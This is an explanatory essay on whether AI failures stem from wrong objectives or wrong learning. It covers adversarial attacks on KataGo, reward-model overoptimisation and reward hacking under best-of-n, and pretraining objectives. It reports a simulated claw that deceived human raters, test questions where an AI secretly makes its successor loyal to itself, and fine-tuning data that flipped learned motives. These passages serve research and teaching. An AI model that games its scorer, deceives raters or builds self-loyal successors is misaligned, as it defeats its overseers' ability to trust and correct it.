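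Suppose the van's objective is to minimize distance, and its model predicts that the bridge is closed 90 percent of the time. The expected distance over the bridge is then 30.7 km, so the van takes the ring road, which happens to be right. If we correct the closure rate to 50 percent, the expected distance falls to 21.5 km, and the van wrongly switches to the bridge. The model's error had been hiding the wrong objective.

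### KataGo and the ring of stones

Go is an unusually good test of the split because the objective and the model are both exact. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine what every move does, and a short program can work out who won any finished game.

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, combines search with a neural network. The network suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search tries some of these moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and chooses a move based on the results. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo trains by playing against itself.

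Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

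The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. With KataGo at 1 million visits, the adversary won 82 percent of 50 games. It won 72 percent at 10 million visits, where a single KataGo move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is not good at Go, and human amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from its games and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help, even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

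In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), KataGo's creator gives a plausible explanation. An "eye" is an empty point inside a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This shortcut can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network probably extends a rule that works for ordinary groups to cases where it doesn't.

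By the definitions used here, this is a learning failure. The objective is to win, and the network's evaluations make KataGo lose. But deeper search reduces the losses, so we could equally say that the search stops too early. Because Go is finite, an unlimited search would play perfectly even with a bad network. A limited search relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions where it stops, so a blind spot in the network also affects the search.

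KataGo lost by the rules of Go, which apply to any opponent. That remains true even though someone could instead blame the designers for training it against too narrow a set of opponents, as with the levels in CoinRun.

An earlier attack by the same researchers is harder to classify. Their adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo was trained to use, a few enemy stones left in its territory denied it the points. Human players usually remove such hopeless stones before counting, so one could argue that the rules didn't capture what people mean by winning. But KataGo still lost by its own written objective. A simple ban on early passing stopped this attack completely, but the ring attack worked despite the ban.

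### Can training or more search fix it?

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. This worked well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New adversaries beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the ring attack.

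| Program under attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, last adversary from training | – | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
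| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*. The rows show that the value of deeper search depends heavily on the attack. Eight times as much search nearly eliminated one adversary's wins, while another still won most of its games against a program with 65,536 visits. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries received different amounts of training.

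Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary won 91 percent of games this way at 512 visits, although the attack worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's training included the repetition rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

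Changing the network may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with the usual kind and reduced the attack's measured probability of success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But they used 24 recorded games, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also looked much better against old attacks than against new ones. KataGo has since released transformer networks, which, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, analyse positions better and misread complicated fights less often. Greater strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of safety from this attack, since the original KataGo was vulnerable even though it was already superhuman.

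Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of groups to cover with hand-made examples. Knowing the exact objective lets us recognise the failure every time it happens, but isn't enough to train a network that avoids it.

### Searching for a high score

In Go, the result of the game eventually corrects a mistaken evaluation, because the rules determine who won. Many other systems search for whatever a learned scorer rates highest and have no exact rule to check the score against.

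The simplest method of this kind is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes *n* answers to the same question, a *reward model* scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model is usually a neural network trained on pairs of answers, each pair labeled with the one people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-n as a search for high-reward outputs, and warns that a larger *n* can make it easier to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

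Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to select answers, and checked the gold scores of the selected answers. As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern they call *overoptimisation*. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the formula

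R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is highest when d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
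| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to the original data. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the fall was smaller.

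The 2022 formula doesn't say how the safe amount of search depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this. In their theoretical model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and K is the square of the distance *d*. Once K passes log M, further search can't raise the achievable gain, and it risks exploiting the scorer's errors. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

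They tested this with reward models of three sizes and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best gold score they reached grew with M much as predicted, and far more slowly than M or √M. The exact form is less certain, because log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest reward model, and slightly better when its training labels were noisy. They too used a large reward model in place of people.

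Other researchers have changed how the system selects its answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic selection method that doesn't require retraining the reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often the selected answer wins a direct comparison. They find that ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this standard and prove that a variant avoids it.

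The van's search did worse because it stopped early, but stopping early can help when a longer search would overoptimise. In the overoptimisation example above, a search that stops after 1,400 answers gives people better results than one that examines 60,000, although the longer search finds higher-scoring answers. Whether a search stops too early therefore depends on how well its objective matches the intended behaviour.

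### The scorer has two roles

A reward model is learned from people's comparisons, and best-of-n then uses it as the objective when searching for high-scoring answers. If the system returns a bad answer with a very high score, the diagnosis depends on which stage we are judging. The reward model is a wrong learned solution if we are judging its training, and a wrong objective if we are judging the search.

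| What we are judging | The objective | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The search | A high score from the reward model | Specification failure |
| The reward model | Agreement with people's judgements | Learning failure, if people would reject the answer |
| The people's judgements | What people actually want | Specification failure, if people would wrongly approve the answer |

When a model writes both a specification and a program, we again need to identify the step that failed. When a search uses a reward model to select an answer, we can often find that step by showing people the selected answer next to an ordinary one. If they prefer the ordinary one, the reward model doesn't match their judgements, and more comparisons of this kind may correct it. Until then, the developers can limit the search.

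KataGo's value estimates also have two roles, as a product of training and as a guide for the search. But the result of the game shows whether an estimate was right, so people don't have to judge it. An agent that receives its goal as text may have neither a final result to check nor a numerical score.

Comparing the reward model with people fails if the people make the same mistake as the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between people's labels and what people want. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to hold the ball, and the people watching approved. A reward model that always agreed with those people would also have given the claw a high score.

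## What is the specification of a model pretrained to predict text?

A reward model has a definite purpose, which is to agree with people's judgements. The language models whose answers it scores are first trained on an objective that involves no judgements, tasks or users. In *pretraining*, developers collect an enormous body of text (the *corpus*), split it into words and pieces of words called *tokens*, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. Researchers call this *self-supervised* learning because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The result is a *base model*. Later stages, known together as *post-training*, turn it into an assistant.

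### What the loss rewards

At each position in the text, the model takes a context c and assigns a probability q(x | c) to every possible next token x. If the next token is x, the loss is −ln q(x | c), measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model assigned probability 1 to the correct token, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Let p(x | c) be the true probability that x comes next in text of the kind the developers collect. The average loss in context c then splits into two parts:

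−Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is the *entropy* of the data. It measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities, so no model can reduce it. The second part, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is the *divergence* of the model from the data, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

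The divergence is never negative because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive number z, with equality only when z = 1. Setting z = q/p gives −KL = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0, with equality only if q = p for every token. The true probabilities are therefore the only ones that give the lowest possible loss.

The total loss averages this over all contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so what the model does there doesn't affect the loss. Two models can therefore both have the lowest possible loss and still continue such a context in completely different ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) concludes that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we can't safely use it for anything, because it could behave arbitrarily outside its training distribution.

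### When the right prediction is false

Suppose a common question has one true answer and one false answer, each a single token, and that in the corpus the false one follows 70 percent of the time. A model that gives the false answer a probability of 5 percent has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.05 − 0.3 ln 0.95, or 2.11 nats. Here are some other models:

| Probability of the false answer | Average loss in nats |
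|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 2.11 |
| 0% | infinite |

The best predictor repeats the falsehood 70 percent of the time. Its loss of 0.61 nats is all entropy, while the more truthful model's loss includes an extra 1.50 nats of divergence. More data or a larger network would only bring a model closer to 70 percent. If the designers wanted true answers, this is a specification failure as clear as the one in the boat race.

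How often users see the false answer also depends on how the developers pick tokens. If they sample from the model's probabilities, it appears 70 percent of the time; if they always take the most likely token, it appears every time. The loss is the same either way because it is calculated from the model's probabilities, not from the tokens the developers pick.

The context matters too. Suppose the question appears 80 times on forums, where 68 of the answers are false, and 20 times in encyclopaedias, where 2 are false. Overall, 70 of the 100 answers are still false. But a model that can tell the two sources apart lowers its average loss from 0.61 to 0.40 nats, so training rewards it for working out who is probably writing. A user who makes the question look like part of an encyclopaedia will then get the false answer only 10 percent of the time.

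### Four candidate specifications

So far we have taken the specification to be a low loss on the whole distribution of text. At least three other specifications are possible, and the same behaviour can satisfy one and violate another.

Training directly reduces the loss on the sample of text that the developers collected. Most long contexts occur only once in that sample, so a model would get the lowest possible loss by reciting the rest of the document word for word. Hardly anyone wants a model that does this, even though it would perfectly meet a specification based only on the sample.

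We could also treat the text itself as the specification, just as some software engineers treat training data as requirements. On one reading, any continuation that people wrote is acceptable. The model may then produce any of them, like the program that may output either 0 or 1, whereas minimizing the loss requires producing each one at the right rate.

Finally, most developers want a useful assistant, which answers truthfully however often people get the question wrong.

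Suppose the question appears ten times in the training sample, and by chance nine of the answers are false. We can compare three models:

| Candidate specification | False 90% of the time | False 70% of the time | Never false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss on the training sample | best possible | worse than necessary | infinite loss |
| Low loss on the whole distribution | worse than necessary | best possible | infinite loss |
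| A continuation that people wrote | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| A useful assistant | wrong | wrong | right |

The model in the first column has overfitted. This is a learning failure if the objective was to predict the whole distribution, but not if it was to predict only the sample. The model in the second column has learned the distribution perfectly. If we wanted an assistant, the objective was wrong, because its loss penalises the model for becoming one.

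Low loss on the whole distribution is probably closest to what developers have in mind during pretraining, because they test models on text they held back. But the measured loss is the entropy of human writing plus the model's divergence from it, and nobody knows that entropy. Subtracting two models' losses cancels the entropy, so we can tell which model is closer to the data, but not how far either is from the best possible predictor. Held-out loss therefore can't show that a model is correct in the way a proof checker can show that a program is.

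There is some evidence that post-training a model into an assistant makes it worse at meeting its specification, if that specification is to predict what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well models predict human behaviour before and after post-training, and the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but the gap between the base and post-trained versions grew.

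### What exactly is the model predicting?

Nobody has written down what "the whole distribution" is, though the phrase sounds definite. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to the view from a camera. A video model learns to predict what a camera will show, and a language model learns to predict what its developers' data collection will pick up after people write text and put it online, and developers scrape and filter it. In their example, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, a perfect predictor of the camera will still predict a picture of a diamond.

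The camera's limits are also unclear. Suppose a user asks a model to continue a newspaper article dated 2050. The model could forecast the news of 2050, or it could write what someone today would write when pretending to be in 2050. The corpus contains no real articles from 2050, so both ways of generalising fit it, and the loss penalises neither. In informal tests, an early OpenAI model often classified articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, but classified the same articles as authentic when they had earlier dates. This is only weak evidence for the second kind of generalisation, since the model could classify an article as inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and as authentic again when it was dated 2100.

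Hubinger and colleagues accept that the original definitions of outer and inner alignment don't fit predictors, and change them. They define the inner problem as getting a model that really is a predictor, rather than, say, an agent pretending to be one. They expect this to be easier than for other objectives because prediction is a simple goal. The outer problem is to use a true predictor safely, which mostly means choosing what to have it predict.

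The outer problem can be serious even if the model predicts perfectly. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if a user asks for research better than any human is likely to produce, the most likely author may be an AI. If so, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. One OpenAI model ended an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it.

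Many alignment researchers describe base models as *simulators*. On this view, the network is like a law of physics in that it determines how a text develops from any starting point but has no preference about what happens. The characters in the text, called *simulacra*, may have goals, and the same network can write a hero and a villain who want opposite things. A better predictor doesn't necessarily produce more capable characters, because accurately predicting a weak chess player often means predicting bad moves.

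This makes it harder to say whose objective we are comparing with the loss. If a prompt begins an email from a con artist and the model continues it with persuasive lies, the model has done what its training rewards, even though the con artist has bad goals. An observer who attributes those goals to the model will wrongly diagnose a learning failure.

Critics object that "simulator" suggests the network predicts text by simulating the author's thinking in order, which wouldn't work for some text. For example, a document might give a scrambled code followed by the password that produced it. The author started from the password, but the model would have to work backwards from the code to predict it, which is far harder. Defenders reply that the simulation is the process of generating text one token at a time, and that they make no claim about how the network makes each prediction. The view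 is sound in this limited sense, but it then gives little basis for predicting what the network will do with unfamiliar text.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to assistants. It proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model* expresses confidence that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that it is the whole explanation. Post-training might also give a model goals of its own, and longer post-training might make future systems less like characters.

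### Predictions that change what they predict

The argument that only the true probabilities minimise the loss assumed that p is fixed. That assumption fails if people act on the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices. If investors trust the model, they sell when it forecasts a fall, and their selling lowers the price.

Suppose that investors stay calm if a model forecasts a 20 percent chance of a market crash, and the chance is then 20 percent. If it forecasts 99 percent, they panic, and the chance rises to 99 percent. Both forecasts match the true probability, so their divergence from it is zero. But the outcome is less certain when investors are calm, so the model's average loss is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.06 when they panic. A model that took its own influence into account when minimising its loss would therefore forecast 99 percent,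 making a crash almost certain.

Ordinary pretraining neither rewards nor discourages this, because the model's predictions never influenced the documents in its corpus. A model that does this and one that doesn't can both reach the lowest possible loss, so the written objective again leaves the choice open. Hubinger and colleagues worry that very predictable worlds are often bad ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. One remedy they discuss is to ask the model only about the past, which its predictions can't affect.

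A slower form of the same feedback can occur even if the model doesn't reason about its influence. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives a hypothetical example in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which developers collect as training data for the next model. Training then reinforces the explanation. If the explanation were subtly wrong, the error would by then be part of the text that defines a correct prediction.

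### Could good examples solve inner alignment?

If a predictor learns whatever is in its corpus, developers could put the behaviour they want into the corpus. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (Dearnaley, 2025) argues that this may largely solve inner alignment. It proposes pretraining on many clearly labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, then having the model continue text labelled "good".

The argument contrasts pretraining with reinforcement learning, where the learner is likely to exploit any behaviour its rater scores too highly. A learner trained on a fixed corpus doesn't have this opportunity. If 99 percent of the examples are good and 1 percent are bad, a capable enough predictor should behave well about 99 percent of the time, at least in situations like those in the corpus. Inner alignment then becomes a matter of preparing data, which developers already know a lot about.

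To lower an error rate of 1 percent, which may sound too high, Dearnaley suggests combining several systems, for instance by majority vote. If three models are each wrong 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. But models with the same training are unlikely to fail independently, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

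Steven Byrnes replied that the most capable systems may need reinforcement learning. People want AI that can invent a new kind of business and run it for years, and no corpus can contain examples of something nobody has done. If reinforcement learning is the only way to build such a system, advice to avoid it amounts to advice not to build the system. Dearnaley answered that developers could use the rater to label a large set of recorded behaviour as good enough or not, and pretrain on the labelled data. Byrnes doubted that they could obtain the right recordings.

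Byrnes also proposed a test case: playing a new variant of chess better than any human, without using reinforcement learning. Another reader pointed out that you could do this by editing the rules in an old chess program. Byrnes conceded the point and suggested that Go would have been a better example. The exchange doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning is necessary, but developers now use a lot of it, so any safety that comes from pretraining has to survive it.

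Other readers argued that supervised learning can go wrong in the same way. A model trained on answers that people like might learn to agree with people and flatter them, just as it might if it were rewarded for those answers. One reader added that asking a model to act as a capable agent already puts it in a situation unlike most of its training text, so we can no longer predict much about what it will do from the proportion of good examples. Dearnaley thought this was more a problem with unusual prompts than with the model, and expected more capable models to cope better with new situations.

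Dearnaley also concedes in a footnote that the behaviour in the corpus isn't well defined in situations so new that there is no single clear way to extend the examples. This seems to me the weakest point in the plan, because people most need a system to be aligned in those situations. We also couldn't say that the model had learned the wrong thing there, since the examples don't determine what the right thing is.

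The evidence available in 2025 was also modest. Dearnaley was responding to *Safety Pretraining*, a paper by Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues. A reader went through its figures for how often attacks got a model to comply with harmful requests. Before safety fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 44.1 percent of the time on an ordinary model and 28.8 percent on one with safer pretraining. Fine-tuning lowered the rates to 1.6 and 0.7 percent, but then training both models on harmless mathematics problems raised them to 38.8 and 23.0 percent. Safer pretraining helped at every stage, but it did not make the later safety training much more durable.

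### Stories about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on an ordinary corpus, and the researchers removed most text about AI from another's. For two more models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction.

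The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and has to choose between making the successor follow the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the assistant's own. The added documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not in the other 1,503.

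| Corpus | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is large but not very surprising, because a base model predicts what an AI assistant would do, and the new documents changed what AI assistants usually do in the corpus. The fall from 40 to 6 percent is better evidence because the effect extended to questions without matching documents.

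Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with text about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. After post-training, the model pretrained with text about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, so that text did not have a lasting harmful effect.

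These are small models by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about deception or seeking power. So the experiment shows that the effect can survive some later training, but not whether it would survive the kind Byrnes had in mind.

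### Is a corpus an objective, a sample or a bias?

During pretraining, the corpus is part of the written objective. The formula for the loss doesn't define an objective without a distribution to predict, and changing the corpus changes which predictions have the lowest loss. None of these experiments changed the formula, but Tice and colleagues changed the objective by changing the examples. Adding better documents therefore repairs a specification.

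The training corpus is also a sample if the developers have a larger body of text in mind. A model of English that has seen very few legal documents will predict them badly, and adding more would help, as extra test cases help a repair tool. The synthetic stories about AI don't fit this description, because the researchers added them to make the corpus less like what people write and more like the behaviour they wanted.

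If the corpus were only an objective, document order shouldn't matter to a perfect optimiser, because the same tokens give the same total loss in any order. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that order does matter in practice. In about a tenth of their documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which an assistant judged the text by a written set of principles. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another only near the end, but the tokens that counted towards the loss were the same for both.

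After identical post-training, the model trained on the comments early followed the principles more closely and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its top values, while the other model's were learning and creativity. The advantage on risky actions was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters trained on five times as much text. However, training on the comments late made the model at least as resistant to attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

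Tice and colleagues had found that adding documents late in training gave most of the benefit. The two teams used different kinds of text and measured different things, so it is hard to say which result is more general. But both results are about how training reaches a solution, which the loss doesn't describe.

Post-training introduces a new objective, and the pretraining corpus can then act only as an inductive bias where the new data allow more than one solution. Tice and colleagues call this bias an *alignment prior*. Their four models all had the same post-training but still behaved differently, as we would expect from such a bias.

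Baines, Bostock and colleagues measured how strong this kind of bias is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They further trained base models on documents about an imaginary world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read about clerks who followed a charter of fair rules, and others read about clerks who chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

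The fine-tuning examples fitted either motive, like the coin that was always at the end of the level. Which motive the model followed depended on the documents it had read earlier. The largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time if it had read about saving money. But the researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, just 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13 percent of the time, despite its earlier training on roughly 190 million tokens of documents.

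This looks like a specification failure by Ngo's test, which is based on how much of the training feedback would have to change. Removing 164 examples would restore the behaviour. The failure would be hard to find through conversation, because the model that mostly chose the cheapest crew still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it.

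## What is the specification when a task is given in the prompt?

Pretraining and fine-tuning adjust a model's weights, the numbers inside the network, but a user's prompt leaves them unchanged. The model has to work out what to do from the prompt, which may contain instructions, examples or both. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although its developers never explicitly trained it to learn from examples in a prompt.

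There are therefore two nested levels. Training fixes how the network turns any prompt into an answer, and each prompt then states a task. The written objective is a loss or a reward in training and whatever the user typed in a single conversation. A bad answer can fail one of these objectives and meet the other.

### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that shapes the whole text. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out which concept it is dealing with. The same ability helps with prompts, because in a biography a nationality often follows a name. If we call the concept behind a prompt its task, the model's prediction is an average over all possible tasks:

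p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | task) × p(task). Here p(task) is the *prior*, the probability the model gives to a task before seeing the prompt.

Suppose a prompt contains positive film reviews, all labelled 1, and negative restaurant reviews, all labelled 0. The labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. Both rules explain every label, so the examples leave the prior as it was. Let the prior be 90 percent for sentiment and 10 percent for topic, and let either rule allow 5 percent of labels to be mistakes. The user can then add positive restaurant reviews labelled 0, which only the topic rule explains:

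| Extra examples | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

If the user wanted the model to answer by topic but it answers by sentiment, there are three possible explanations. The prompt may be ambiguous, as it is without the extra examples. The prior may be poor. If the model gave topic a prior of one in a million, two extra examples would raise its probability to only about 0.04 percent. Or the inference may be faulty, with the network failing to combine a 10 percent prior and the two extra examples as the formula requires.

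Xie and colleagues prove that the error approaches the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. Their assumptions rule out all three problems: the intended task must be distinguishable from the others, the prior must give it some weight, and the model must match its training distribution exactly. Prompts also differ from ordinary documents, since a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to provide enough information about the task to outweigh this mismatch.

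An ambiguous prompt is a specification failure by the user, while a poor prior and faulty inference are problems in the model. But a poor prior may accurately summarize the corpus. If people hardly ever sort reviews by topic, a perfect predictor should expect them not to, so the prior is not a fault as measured by the prediction loss. Faulty inference is also hard to detect from the loss. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, Xie and colleagues found that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

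It is uncertain how closely real models follow the formula. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate a condition that Bayesian learners must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. The condition is that a learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. The formula is still a useful standard for locating faults, even if no network computes it. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes another analysis that makes a similar division between error from learning how to learn and error within a single task.

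### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran the review experiment and many similar ones in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt had 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well, and the test used 1,200 cases on which the rules gave different answers. They compared the original GPT-3 with a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions.

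Both models were strongly biased toward sentiment over the alternatives, which included topic, length and final punctuation. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The original model tended to use shallow clues, such as how many words the sentences shared, while the instruction-tuned model tended to use their meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule. Averaged over all the tasks, the models followed that rule in these shares of the test cases:

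| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the intended feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, eight of the 16 examples contradicted the unwanted rule, but the instruction-tuned model still followed it almost half the time. With the 5 percent error rate from the review example, eight such examples should multiply the odds in favour of the intended rule by about 17 billion. No sensible prior could outweigh that, so the model's inference was probably faulty. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising familiar tasks, and not only by learning the relation between inputs and labels.

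The results also varied widely around these averages. With suitable labels, the instruction-tuned model sorted sentences by whether they came from government documents or fiction 95.5 percent of the time. When the intended feature was sentence length, it sorted by length 22.8 percent of the time with labels of the same kind. Si and colleagues ran these experiments in January 2023, and current models may use examples differently.

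### "What's 6?"

An instruction can cover a case that the examples leave out. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt about a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. According to the instruction, the expressions have "zero or more unknown variables", and the system asks for the value of any unknown before giving the answer. The prompt then included ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns.

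The language model Gopher usually generated the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it also generated a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it output 8. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

The ten examples alone don't show that Gopher was wrong, because "ask at least once" fits all of them. We saw the same problem in programming by example. But the instruction explicitly includes expressions with no unknowns, and 6 + 2 has none. Judged by the instruction, asking a question about 6 + 2 is a learning failure, and an unusually clear one because the objective was written down separately from the examples.

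The user still made the failure more likely by choosing ten examples that all had two unknowns. Gopher was also trained on a different objective, predicting text. After ten dialogues in which the computer asks a question first, another question may be a reasonable prediction. A reply that is wrong under the user's instruction can therefore be acceptable under the pretraining loss.

### A reward that the model has to infer

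In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike defines inner misalignment for systems that work out their task as they go. He starts from *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. The policy keeps its memory across several attempts at a task, and training then updates its weights according to how well it did.

Leike considers a version in which the policy never sees its reward. During training, the developers compute the reward after the attempts and use it only to update the weights. To do well, the policy has to recognise success from its observations, so it must learn some internal representation of the reward. The policy is inner misaligned if, on a new task, this implicit reward function doesn't match the one the developers want.

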